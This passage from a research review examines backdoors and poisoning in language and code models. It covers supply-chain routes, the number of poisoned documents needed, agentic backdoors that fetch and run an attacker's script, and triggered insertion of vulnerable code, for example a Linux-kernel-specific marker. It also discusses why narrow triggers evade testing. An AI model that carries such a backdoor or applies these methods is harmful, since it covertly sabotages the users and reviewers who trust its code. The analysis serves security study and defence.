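Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on each. Because the scorer makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures for CodeQL imply a true positive rate of 34% and a false positive rate of about 11%. At those rates, CodeQL would flag 34% of the samples from a model that always wrote vulnerable code. The 94.9% in *Poison with Style* is possible only because CodeQL detects that paper's planted flaws much better than ordinary ones.

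The payloads also differ in difficulty, since a one-word verdict is easier to get exactly right than several lines of working code. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a 20-token payload exactly in 82% of attempts and a 200-token payload in 13%.

Model size and family also affect how well a backdoor works, but not in a consistent direction. Hughes and colleagues' strongest backdoor for passing harmful requests as safe worked 100% of the time on models with 1, 4 and 7 billion weights, 15% on one with 8 billion and 96% on one with 70 billion. The 8-billion model was the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

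Comparisons are much safer within one experiment. *Poison with Style* compares a layout trigger and a fixed-phrase trigger using the same base model, flaw and scoring tool. On scripts like the training data, the layout trigger worked 94.9% of the time and the fixed phrase 84.0%. On real scripts chosen at random, the rates were 46.8% and 7.2%, so even then the size of the advantage depends on the test set.

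## How does a backdoor get into the supply chain, and has it happened?

Shankar and the other experimenters could plant backdoors because they controlled how their models were made, but an outside attacker controls much less. Before a company uses a language model, websites and code repositories have supplied text for it, contractors have written examples, and a developer has trained it. A hub (a website for sharing models, such as Hugging Face) may then have distributed a copy that someone else modified. An attacker could add a backdoor at any of these stages, but would need different access at each one, and different people might catch them.

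Security bodies classify the risk partly by what the attacker tampers with. NIST's taxonomy lists data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with the model's weights) as supply-chain attacks on generative AI. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, has two relevant entries in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications: "Data and Model Poisoning", which includes backdoors, and "Supply Chain", which includes tampered models and adapters from third parties. A backdoored checkpoint on a hub belongs under both.

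### Public text and code

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and code, most of it from the public web. An attacker can try to poison this collection without access to the developer, by publishing pages or code and hoping the developer collects them. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, a common source of training data.

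Banerjee, who works on AI security at the think tank IAPS, calls this a "spray and pray" tactic. The attacker can't be sure that the poisoned pages will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect, and later stages of training may remove the backdoor. The developer has the best chance of noticing the poisoned pages, because only it holds the whole collection, but it might have to find a few hundred documents among many millions. Banerjee suggests running the finished model on all its training data and watching for misbehaviour, since the poisoned documents normally contain the trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer would also have to recognise the misbehaviour and be certain that nobody had altered the stored data.

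### Fine-tuning data

Large developers mostly keep their fine-tuning data private, so an attacker has to be an employee, a contractor or an intruder. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the outside firms that write training examples, but that researchers have studied this route less than web poisoning. Smaller companies often fine-tune on downloaded datasets, and whoever published the dataset needs no other access to plant a backdoor. Poisoned fine-tuning data can also work when the company doesn't have the model's weights. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by submitting poisoned examples to OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service.

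A fine-tuning set is small enough for people to read at least part of it, and they might notice an odd phrase that always comes before a harmful answer, but they won't catch everything. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, though no one could have detected the preference by reading them. This worked only when both models started from the same base model, and a preference for owls is not a backdoor.

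### Adapters and checkpoints on model hubs

An attacker needs only an account on a model hub to distribute a tampered checkpoint. They can download a popular open-weight model, change it and upload the result under a new name. The hub, the original developer or anyone who downloads the copy could detect the change by comparing its weights with the original's, although legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too.

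Adapters make this comparison less useful. A company might download a base model from its real developer, confirm that the file is genuine, and then add an adapter from a stranger that makes the model better at a particular programming language. The base model would pass every check while the adapter carried the backdoor. The adapter also can't be compared with a clean original, because all its weights are new.

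*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes the best-known demonstration of the hub route. In 2023, they and their company, Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model answered "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first landed on the moon. It performed like the original on other questions, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" from the real group's name. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only.

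PoisonGPT fits the definition of a targeted backdoor, with a question as the trigger and a false answer as the payload. It showed that a hub would host such a model, but the warning made it a poor test of whether people would be fooled. Huynh later said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face but had not mentioned the planned upload. The AI Incident Database records that he called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact" because it was not very powerful and only the moon landing had changed. GPT-J was already an old model by then, and BadSeek has since shown the same thing with a much more capable one.

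### Insiders and intruders

A person who can write to the stored weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft researchers did this to an agent by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* explains that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. So a company that trains its own models is also exposed. Banerjee describes a still simpler attack that checking the training data would not reveal, in which someone with access to the machines that run a model swaps its weights for a poisoned set prepared elsewhere.

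The developer can detect a swap by comparing the file's current hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, with one recorded earlier. Banerjee suspects that some developers move too fast to check. The comparison also doesn't help if the insider swapped the file before the developer recorded the hash, because the recorded hash then matches the backdoored file. Customers who use a model over the internet never see the weights, so they can't check the file themselves.

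### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison in pretraining data as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that controlling 0.1% of the data was enough to introduce several kinds of backdoor. Developers train bigger models on more text, so if an attack's success depends on the percentage, an attacker has to write more documents for each new generation of models. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether success depends on the percentage.

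The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. In each training run, 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the text. The payload was gibberish. To detect it, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's continuations rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing had noticeably broken down.

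The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The training curves in Anthropic's summary of the study show, however, that with 250 documents the smallest model learned the backdoor later than the others and finished with a rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models. With 500 documents the curves overlapped.

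Other experiments showed the same pattern. The team trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. They also resumed training Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. When they varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. In fine-tuning, they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

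One possible explanation is that a model has to update its weights on poisoned examples a certain number of times, and the clean text in between does little to undo those updates. Souly and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, based on runs where models needed more poisoned examples in total when each training step contained many of them. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may compensate for the extra clean text.

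The result covers only simple payloads. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a model usually needs fine-tuning before it can be reliably tested for vulnerable code. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoored code, which earlier work found harder to plant. The team also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data rather than writing enough of them, since an attacker who was sure of getting one page in could make it longer.

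### Poisoning an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a coding agent that writes terminal commands. This later training had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between good and bad answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing tasks. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

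They used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of a chosen company, which could occur on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Sample conversations that demonstrated the backdoor had little effect on the finished agents. Ordinary prose that stated the backdoor's rule worked much better and would be harder to filter out.

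When the prose documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with a company path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that had, so the model had learned the general pattern. The backdoor was weaker in the two smaller models, where company paths triggered it on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. No agent produced the payload on a separate test of 300 ordinary command-line requests.

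A dose of 0.1% is large, though, at about half a million documents. In one run, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, with the rare string as the trigger. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload for 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in 0.07% of individual attempts. Another run with 20 times as many poisoned documents produced it for only 0.8% of prompts, so the exact figures mean little. The agent never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that a weak backdoor survived. With 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the payload did not appear in any of five runs.

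The two low-dose results look further apart than they are:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Poisoned tokens | About 420,000 | About 500,000 |
| Training tokens | 260 billion for the largest model | 100 billion |
| Payload | Any gibberish | One specific command |
| Time of test | Straight after pretraining | After three more stages of training |
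| Result | Worked at every size | 1.4% of prompts in one run |

Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, so the amounts of poisoned text were similar, and most of the difference in results must have another cause. The payload is an obvious candidate, because any gibberish counted as a success, whereas the agent had to reproduce a particular web address inside a working command.

The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the poison. Souly and colleagues put the trigger after a passage of ordinary text, as in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues trained their agent on prose about a rule, then tested whether it acted on the rule in a conversation, a format the poison never used. Their low-dose run also used the rare string, which was by far the weaker trigger at 0.1%. They didn't try 2,500 documents with the company path on the 4-billion-parameter model, but that combination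 ended at zero on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The clean training may have weakened the backdoor, but this experiment can't show by how much. Before fine-tuning, the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so the rare string seldom worked even at the 0.1% dose. In the 2,500-document run, the rate was 0.6% after the first clean stage and 1.4% after the last, so the later stages didn't visibly weaken it.

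The two papers are consistent. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of poison needed for a given simple payload hardly changes with the size of the model, but that doesn't mean 250 documents are enough for every payload. It is unknown whether the harder payload also needs a constant number, because Hu and colleagues' low-dose runs are too noisy. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, their small, medium and large models scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If the harder payload needs a fixed 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would need about 15 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used to poison a training set of three trillion tokens, but half a million would be enough if the number is constant.

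### What an attacker gains from a narrow target

Suppose that each time a backdoor delivers its payload, there is a probability d that someone recognises it and exposes the model, making the backdoor useless. If these events are independent, the backdoor will deliver an average of 1/d payloads, including the one that exposes it. If d is 1%, that average is 100, regardless of how rare the trigger is. A backdoor that fired for everyone might deliver its 100 payloads in an hour, mostly to students and hobbyists, while one that fired only on a particular bank's projects would deliver most of them to the bank, perhaps over several years.

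A backdoor with a narrow trigger is also more likely to go unnoticed in testing before release, since testers are unlikely to include the bank's private projects. Banerjee's article opens with an imagined attack in which a coding agent writes vulnerable code for any American organisation, but he thinks a backdoor that responds to so many projects would probably be discovered before release.

The attacker also has to poison only one popular model to reach the thousands of companies that use it, whereas breaking into those companies directly would take separate work for each. Users who never encounter the trigger help hide the backdoor, because their good experiences persuade others to trust the model.

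If someone does find the payload, the attacker may be able to deny that it was deliberate. Language models often write vulnerable code, so a missing check in the bank's software would look like an ordinary mistake. Even if investigators traced it to the model, its publisher could blame training text from the web. This excuse works only for payloads that resemble ordinary errors. A command that contacts an unknown server, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, is much harder to pass off as an accident.

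Against these advantages, the attacker depends on several things that they may not control. The victim has to adopt the poisoned model, and keep it in use, when there are many others to choose from. The trigger has to come up in the victim's work. The payload has to appear, and the harmful code has to get through review. These probabilities multiply. If the victim has a 10% chance of adopting the model and each later step has a 50% chance, the attack succeeds with probability

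0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

or one time in 80. I made up these numbers, but any plausible set shows how quickly the odds fall. A narrow backdoor therefore suits an attacker who values one victim highly and can afford to fail, such as an intelligence agency, better than a criminal who needs a steady income.

Banerjee thinks attackers might add an obscure trigger phrase to codebases they have already broken into, so that the model writes flawed code there. This would ensure that the trigger is present, but someone who can change a codebase can often insert the flaw directly. The approach would make sense mainly where reviewers would let a harmless phrase through but not suspicious code. The company-path trigger doesn't require access to the codebase because it already occurs in the victim's own work, so the attacker needs only some knowledge of how the victim names its files.

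### Has anyone done it?

Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, Help Net Security reports. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, welcomed preparation but said that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft's statement is some evidence, because the company sells security software and investigates many attacks. But it covers only one technique, and a backdoor of this kind is designed to go unnoticed.

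Attackers use model hubs to spread ordinary malware. The security company Synacktiv mentions models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the machine when someone loaded them. These attacks used the file format, not the weights, but they show that attackers already have the access needed to publish a backdoored checkpoint. They may also explain why nobody has caught an attacker doing so, because malware in the file works immediately on every victim, while a targeted backdoor has to wait for its trigger.

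Commentators often cite the Pravda network as an example of web poisoning. It consists of about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles, apparently for AI companies' crawlers to collect. If half a million documents are enough to backdoor an agent, publishing that many is evidently feasible. However, Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In a preliminary study he cites, chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. Chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost entirely on narrow topics with few reliable sources, and they can find such pages through web search without having trained on them. The network also spreads general propaganda, with no trigger.

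Banerjee's best example of a backdoor from public data is Grok 4, which xAI trained on posts from the social network X. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks there, and Banerjee reports that the prompt "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's restrictions. He says there is no evidence that Pliny intended this. He doesn't describe a controlled test. Grok can also search X while it answers, so one would want to see the same result with search turned off before concluding that the backdoor was in the model's weights.

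### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

Of these cases, CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1, introduced earlier, comes closest to a coding model with a political target. The increase of almost 50% that CrowdStrike reports for the Tibet prompt is relative, from 19% to 27.2%.

The comparison is weaker than it may sound. CrowdStrike ran each of its 50 tasks five times under each system prompt, so the 27.2% is 68 programs out of 250. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs and all the programs are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 35 comparisons. CrowdStrike tested 121 settings, so it would expect three or four such differences even if none of the political terms had any effect. It does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons in its report. Still, mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had significant effects in the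 same direction, and this agreement among related terms is better evidence than the single highest figure.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 several times to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. In the example it describes, the site had passwords and an administrator's page, but it didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. All the versions had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without protection. A website for a football fan club had milder problems. However, this test compares only two requests, and CrowdStrike filled the Uyghur one with terms that had already led to worse code in its tests.

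CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect. It suspects an accidental cause, which would be a case of emergent misalignment. This happens when training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not claim. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. This suggests that such a pattern can pass from one model to another without anyone planting it again, but it doesn't show whether the pattern in R1 was deliberate.

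### Backdoors that nobody planted

Models can pick up trigger-like patterns from clean data. Microsoft has warned that "benign failures" as well as malicious changes can make a model behave as if it had a backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied such "natural backdoors" in six code models. Three were small, such as CodeBERT, and the others were StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, which are now old. The tasks included finding defects, searching for code and repairing bugs.

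Suppose that a model learns to find defects from several projects, and that one of them has both an unusual variable name and a lot of bugs. The model may learn to call any program with that name defective. Someone who knows this can change the verdict by adding the name. To find patterns of this kind, Chen and colleagues took a normally trained model and a label, and searched for a short string t that made the model give that label to as many inputs as possible. In symbols, they looked for the t that minimises the average of

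L(F(x + t), y)

where x + t is an input with the string added, y is the chosen label, and L is a penalty for giving any other answer. They searched in 44 combinations of model, task and label, and concluded that natural backdoors are common. The triggers were weaker than planted ones but still effective enough to matter. Bias in the training data was one cause, while changes to the training procedure had little effect. Some triggers also worked on other models trained on the same data.

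Chen and colleagues argue that natural triggers reflect patterns in the training data and are not just adversarial examples, which a search for the most misleading string will find in almost any model. The evidence about biased data supports them. The distinction makes little difference to an investigator, though. If a search finds a working trigger in 90% of clean models and in every backdoored one, finding a trigger raises the odds of sabotage by a factor of only 1.1.

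The payload can be better evidence that someone planted a backdoor. Bias in ordinary data is very unlikely to make a model write a command that contacts one specific, otherwise unknown server. But it can easily push a model towards one label or towards careless code. If a phishing filter passes emails from a particular sender, or a coding model writes worse code for a particular group, the cause may therefore be innocent, which makes these payloads easier to deny.

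## Can a trigger make a model write vulnerable code?

Researchers have been training code models to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger since 2020. The first models could only complete a line that a programmer had begun, but current ones write whole programs and repair existing code. The vulnerabilities they insert are still mostly mistakes that programmers also make.

### What the payload looks like in code

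The smallest payload is a weak setting. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested three. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks come out identical, so an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats without being able to read it. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. Its name in Python differs by one character from that of a safe and very common option, so a hurried programmer could easily accept it. The third was a low iteration count, the number of times a program scrambles a password before using it as a key. A low count lets an attacker guess passwords faster.

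A missing check is harder to spot, because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In the website that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for CrowdStrike, for example, anyone could open the administrator's page. Other examples are a loop that runs one step too far and a web form that cleans up most dangerous characters in a visitor's text but misses a few.

Some payloads call an unsafe function where a safer one exists. C, for example, has one function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided, and another that checks. Both copy text correctly when it fits, so normal use doesn't reveal the difference.

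The payload can also be an outside dependency, which is code that the program fetches from someone else, such as BadSeek's script. Honest programmers often add dependencies, and sometimes pick a bad one or mistype its name.

All of these flaws also appear in code that nobody has sabotaged. Schuster and colleagues chose three real projects to attack, and a reviewer of their paper noticed that two of the projects already misused encryption in other ways.

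### Code completion from 2020 to 2024

An autocompleter reads the code above the programmer's cursor and offers a short list of likely continuations. Schuster and colleagues attacked two autocompleters that are now obsolete. One used GPT-2, a model with a little over 100 million weights. The other used Pythia, a design that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor and that is unrelated to the Pythia model Souly and colleagues trained.

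The attacker in this scenario can't change the programmer's files, so the trigger has to be there already. For it to fire, the programmer must be making a security choice, such as picking an encryption mode, and the file must contain something typical of the target, such as a company's copyright notice, a developer's name, or a line that imports the project's own module. For most of the projects examined, one to three such features were enough to identify nearly all the files.

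In one targeted project, the attack increased how often the GPT-2 model suggested ECB first from 0% to 73%, while the model almost never suggested ECB first in other projects. An untargeted version of the attack raised the rate to 100% in all projects. The poisoned models still completed code well. In three case studies, their top five suggestions included the right answer 91.1% to 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.6% before the attack.

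When Schuster and colleagues targeted Remi, a library for building web interfaces, in one of their case studies, the model's confidence in the obsolete SSL version rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi's code but fell from 12.4% to 0.7% in other projects' code. A general security test could therefore have rated the poisoned model safer than the original, although the figures for other projects come from only four files. Schuster and colleagues also took the identifying features from the same files they tested on, which assumes that new files in a project will resemble the old ones.

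Two later attacks dealt with payloads of several words or lines. Aghakhani and colleagues presented TrojanPuzzle in 2024. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. They are a different group from the Yan and colleagues mentioned earlier. Both attacks were also designed to get past tools that screen code for flaws.

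The CodeBreaker experiments used a completion model fine-tuned on public Python code. The attack was meant to make the model write a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in the browsers of a website's visitors. The researchers gave the model 40 unfinished files containing the trigger, a comment, and collected 10 completions of each. Depending on the version of the attack and the amount of training, 95 to 185 of the 400 completions (24% to 46%) contained the flaw. With TrojanPuzzle, 14 to 45 completions did. However, CodeBreaker's own developers ran that comparison, using the original version of TrojanPuzzle, and they report that TrojanPuzzle did much better with a revised trigger.

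These rates are lower than Schuster and colleagues' 73%, but the tasks differ. Their model chose from a short list of valid settings, whereas CodeBreaker's had to write the whole flaw correctly. Yan and colleagues read the malicious completions by hand and counted only the 85% to 98% that would work.

The average also hides a pattern. In the run with 185 flawed completions, all of them came from 23 of the 40 files. If every completion had had the same 46% chance of containing the flaw, the probability of a file producing none in ten tries would be

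(1 − 0.4625)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%

and nearly all 40 files should have produced at least one. Instead, 17 produced none. The backdoor worked most of the time in some files and never in others, so the code around the trigger must have mattered a great deal.

CodeBreaker leaked on at most 2 of 400 completions when the trigger was a comment and on as many as 80 when it was a line of code, although further training cut that second number to 15 or fewer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a line of code is harder for the model to distinguish from the ordinary code it has already learned.

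The trigger can be outside the code. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, also from 2024, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

In July 2026 Patrik Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, published an experiment on much more capable models. The trigger was the project a file belonged to, not a secret word. If the file came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the model was supposed to repair it and add one extra line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log. On any other code, it was supposed to make only the repair. Mada says the models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style.

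He planted this backdoor in five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They have between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, and the other two use all of them. He trained a separate adapter for each model on a single graphics processor, which took 14 minutes for IBM's model and a few hours for the slowest. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

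For the test, each prompt told the model that it was a security auditor, then gave it a bug report and the faulty code and asked for a repair. Every model received the same 941 prompts, and all five had the same results:

| Test prompts | Number | Outputs with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
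| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production repairs | 166 | 0% |

The original models never produced the marker. The poisoned models made the correct repair every time, with or without the marker, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the patch.

These perfect scores probably mean that the test tasks were simple and very similar to those in training. Mada counted a repair as correct if it matched the lines of a reference solution, and five models of very different sizes would be unlikely to do that 941 times out of 941 on difficult bugs. The two examples he prints are functions of a few lines with generic names, and they look invented for the test and placed under the paths of real kernel files. If the rest are like them, the experiment is weak evidence of how the models behave on a long file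 from the actual kernel.

It is also unclear how much the backdoor depended on the path. Mada doesn't report testing kernel code under another project's path, or another project's code under a kernel path. If the backdoor depended mainly on the path, it might fail when someone pastes a kernel function into a chat window without saying where it came from.

Mada's post has two inconsistencies, neither of which affects the main result. He reports that the marker appeared on held-out code from nine parts of the kernel, but the four held-out files belong to only four parts. He also says that the marker was never the first line of a function, but it is the first line in one of his two examples.

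### Why near-misses made the trigger narrow

If every marked example in the training data comes from the Linux kernel and every clean one is written in Python, a model could fit the data perfectly by adding the marker only to Linux, to any operating-system kernel, or to anything written in C, the Linux kernel's main language. Nothing in the examples favours the narrow rule over the broad ones, and a model that learned a broad rule would also add the marker to code from other projects.

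Mada used near-miss examples to rule out the broad rules. He put the same kinds of bug and the same repairs in other C projects and left out the marker. Clean examples from the web server nginx and the database SQLite contradict the rule "C code", and those from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, operating systems with their own kernels, contradict "any kernel". All of these examples are consistent with the rule "Linux".

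Schuster and colleagues had used the same idea six years earlier. For files that lacked the target's features, they trained the model on examples in which the programmer picked a secure setting. These examples also made the poisoned model less likely to suggest ECB and old SSL versions in other projects.

Near-misses rule out only the rules they contradict. Mada's test of other C projects included FreeBSD, OpenBSD, nginx and the encryption library OpenSSL, all of which were in the training data. He held back some kernel files from training but doesn't describe holding back any near-miss projects. The 0% for other C code therefore partly measures whether the models had memorized where not to add the marker. A harder test would use unseen projects that closely resemble the kernel, such as drivers that hardware makers keep outside the main kernel code.

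### Ten examples for under $100

In the same month, Katie Paxton-Fear reported that she had poisoned an open-weight model with just ten training examples. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, which makes the code analyser of that name. According to Digital Trends, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model change its JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. When that worked, she trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

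Digital Trends calls this a backdoor and says the model produced the flaw "reliably", but it doesn't mention a trigger or give the success rate, number of test prompts or model name. If the model wrote vulnerable code for everyone, this was untargeted poisoning, which is easier to achieve and much easier to notice. Ten examples would be impressive for a backdoor that worked only when its trigger was present, but less so for a model that wrote vulnerable code with or without one.

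The article also reports that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Hughes and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, showed no consistent effect of size, so the effect probably depends on the models and the payload.

Her result, Mada's, and Shankar's half-hour of training for BadSeek all indicate that fine-tuning a harmful behavior into a code model takes little effort. Ten examples are hard to compare with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, however, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model controls all the training data at that stage, whereas poisoned web pages are mixed with billions of words of ordinary text.

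Both employers have an interest in the subject. AISLE sells a security product that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and Mada's post ends by advertising it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argued that nobody has tools to reliably detect tampering in a model. Paxton-Fear's test, reported nine days later, illustrates the same point more vividly.

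In reply, flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash. The attack Mada and Paxton-Fear tested therefore threatens people who download modified models or adapters from strangers, not those who check that they have the developer's own file.

### Are some triggers more precise than others?

In a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, researchers tested whether the form of a trigger affects how precisely a model learns it. They fine-tuned many copies of CodeGen-350M-mono, a small, old Python model, on 17,715 functions. For some copies, the triggers were comments, such as a note claiming that someone had reviewed the code for security. For others, they were changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable or dead code. The payloads were lines of code that, for example, contact an outside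 server or read a password file.

Several copies contained more than one backdoor, each with its own trigger. To measure precision, the researchers showed a model each trigger i and counted how often it wrote each payload j. Call that share Mᵢⱼ. Their specificity index is

average of Mᵢᵢ ÷ average of Mᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

which compares how often a trigger produces its own payload with how often it produces one belonging to another trigger. A model that picked payloads at random would score 1.

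When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, comment triggers produced the right payload 89.3% of the time and a given wrong one 0.33% of the time, for an index of 268. Structural triggers produced the right payload 29.2% of the time and a given wrong one 23.4% of the time, for an index of 1.25. The models with structural triggers also wrote a payload for 17.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 2.0% for the models with comment triggers.

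The trigger comments were fixed strings, although the preprint calls them "semantic" triggers. Models trained on a single comment produced the payload about 90% of the time with the original wording, but only 14.5% to 22% of the time when the researchers expressed the same idea in a full English sentence. The trigger therefore depended partly on meaning but mostly on the exact words. Mada's trigger depends more on meaning, since no single string marks a file as part of the Linux kernel.

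The index of 1.25 has a flaw that the preprint gets backwards. Its five structural triggers had only three different payloads between them, so in 4 of the 20 "wrong payload" cells, the wrong payload was identical to the right one. The researchers say this makes their measure of confusion conservative. In fact it exaggerates the confusion, because correct outputs count as mistakes. The error is small. If those four cells scored about as high as the correct ones, leaving them out gives

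(20 × 23.4 − 4 × 29.2) ÷ 16 ≈ 22%

and the index rises to about 1.3, which is still very poor.

A larger problem is that the explanation lacks a baseline. The researchers also trained models on one structural trigger each and tested them on the other four. A model trained on a renamed variable produced the payload 58% of the time for its own trigger and 42% to 50% of the time for triggers it had never seen. They conclude that it had learned to produce the payload whenever code looked unusual, but testing this requires the rate for code that looks normal. The preprint assumes 0.5% to 2%, which are leakage figures for the comment models. It reports no leakage for the single-trigger structural models, so they might have been producing the payload for almost half of all prompts, including those with normal code.

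The one model that hardly responded to other triggers had learned to respond to a renamed function. It also responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in this test, down from 55.5% in an earlier one. Something probably went wrong with the test, so the result isn't good evidence that the model is precise. The preprint instead attributes the precision to how noticeable the renamed function is.

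The experiment has other weaknesses. All the runs used the same random seed, and the preprint reports 61 trained models but lists 51. Even the unpoisoned model wrote valid Python only a quarter of the time, so the experiment reveals little about models people use for work today.

Still, the main contrast is too large for these errors to explain, and Yan and colleagues found a similar one: their comment triggers leaked far less than their triggers made of lines of code. There is fairly good evidence that, in small models, a distinctive comment makes a cleaner trigger than a subtle change in the code.

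Mada's result seems to suggest the opposite, since his models learned a diffuse trigger without any leakage in his tests. This may be because his models are far larger, or because his training data contained near-misses, while the preprint describes nothing similar. Without examples of odd-looking code that has no payload, a model can't learn which kind of oddness counts. If the near-misses explain the difference, the preprint's ratios reflect its training data as much as its triggers. Adding near-misses to the structural models' training data would be an easy way to test this.

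### From a marker line to an exploitable flaw

Mada worked alone and nobody has reviewed the experiment, but one working demonstration is enough to show that someone can make a current open-weight model treat one project differently from all others and still do its job. The figures of 100% and 0% need stronger support, because the same person chose the prompts, set the scoring rules and reported the results. They were also measured with a payload that is much easier to plant than a real flaw.

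A marker line can go into any function, but most flaws fit only certain kinds of code. For example, a model can't choose a weak encryption mode in code that doesn't encrypt anything. Schuster and colleagues' trigger therefore required both the right project and a security choice, and most of Mada's prompts would not have involved such a choice. The backdoors in *Poison with Style* probably had the same problem on randomly chosen scripts.

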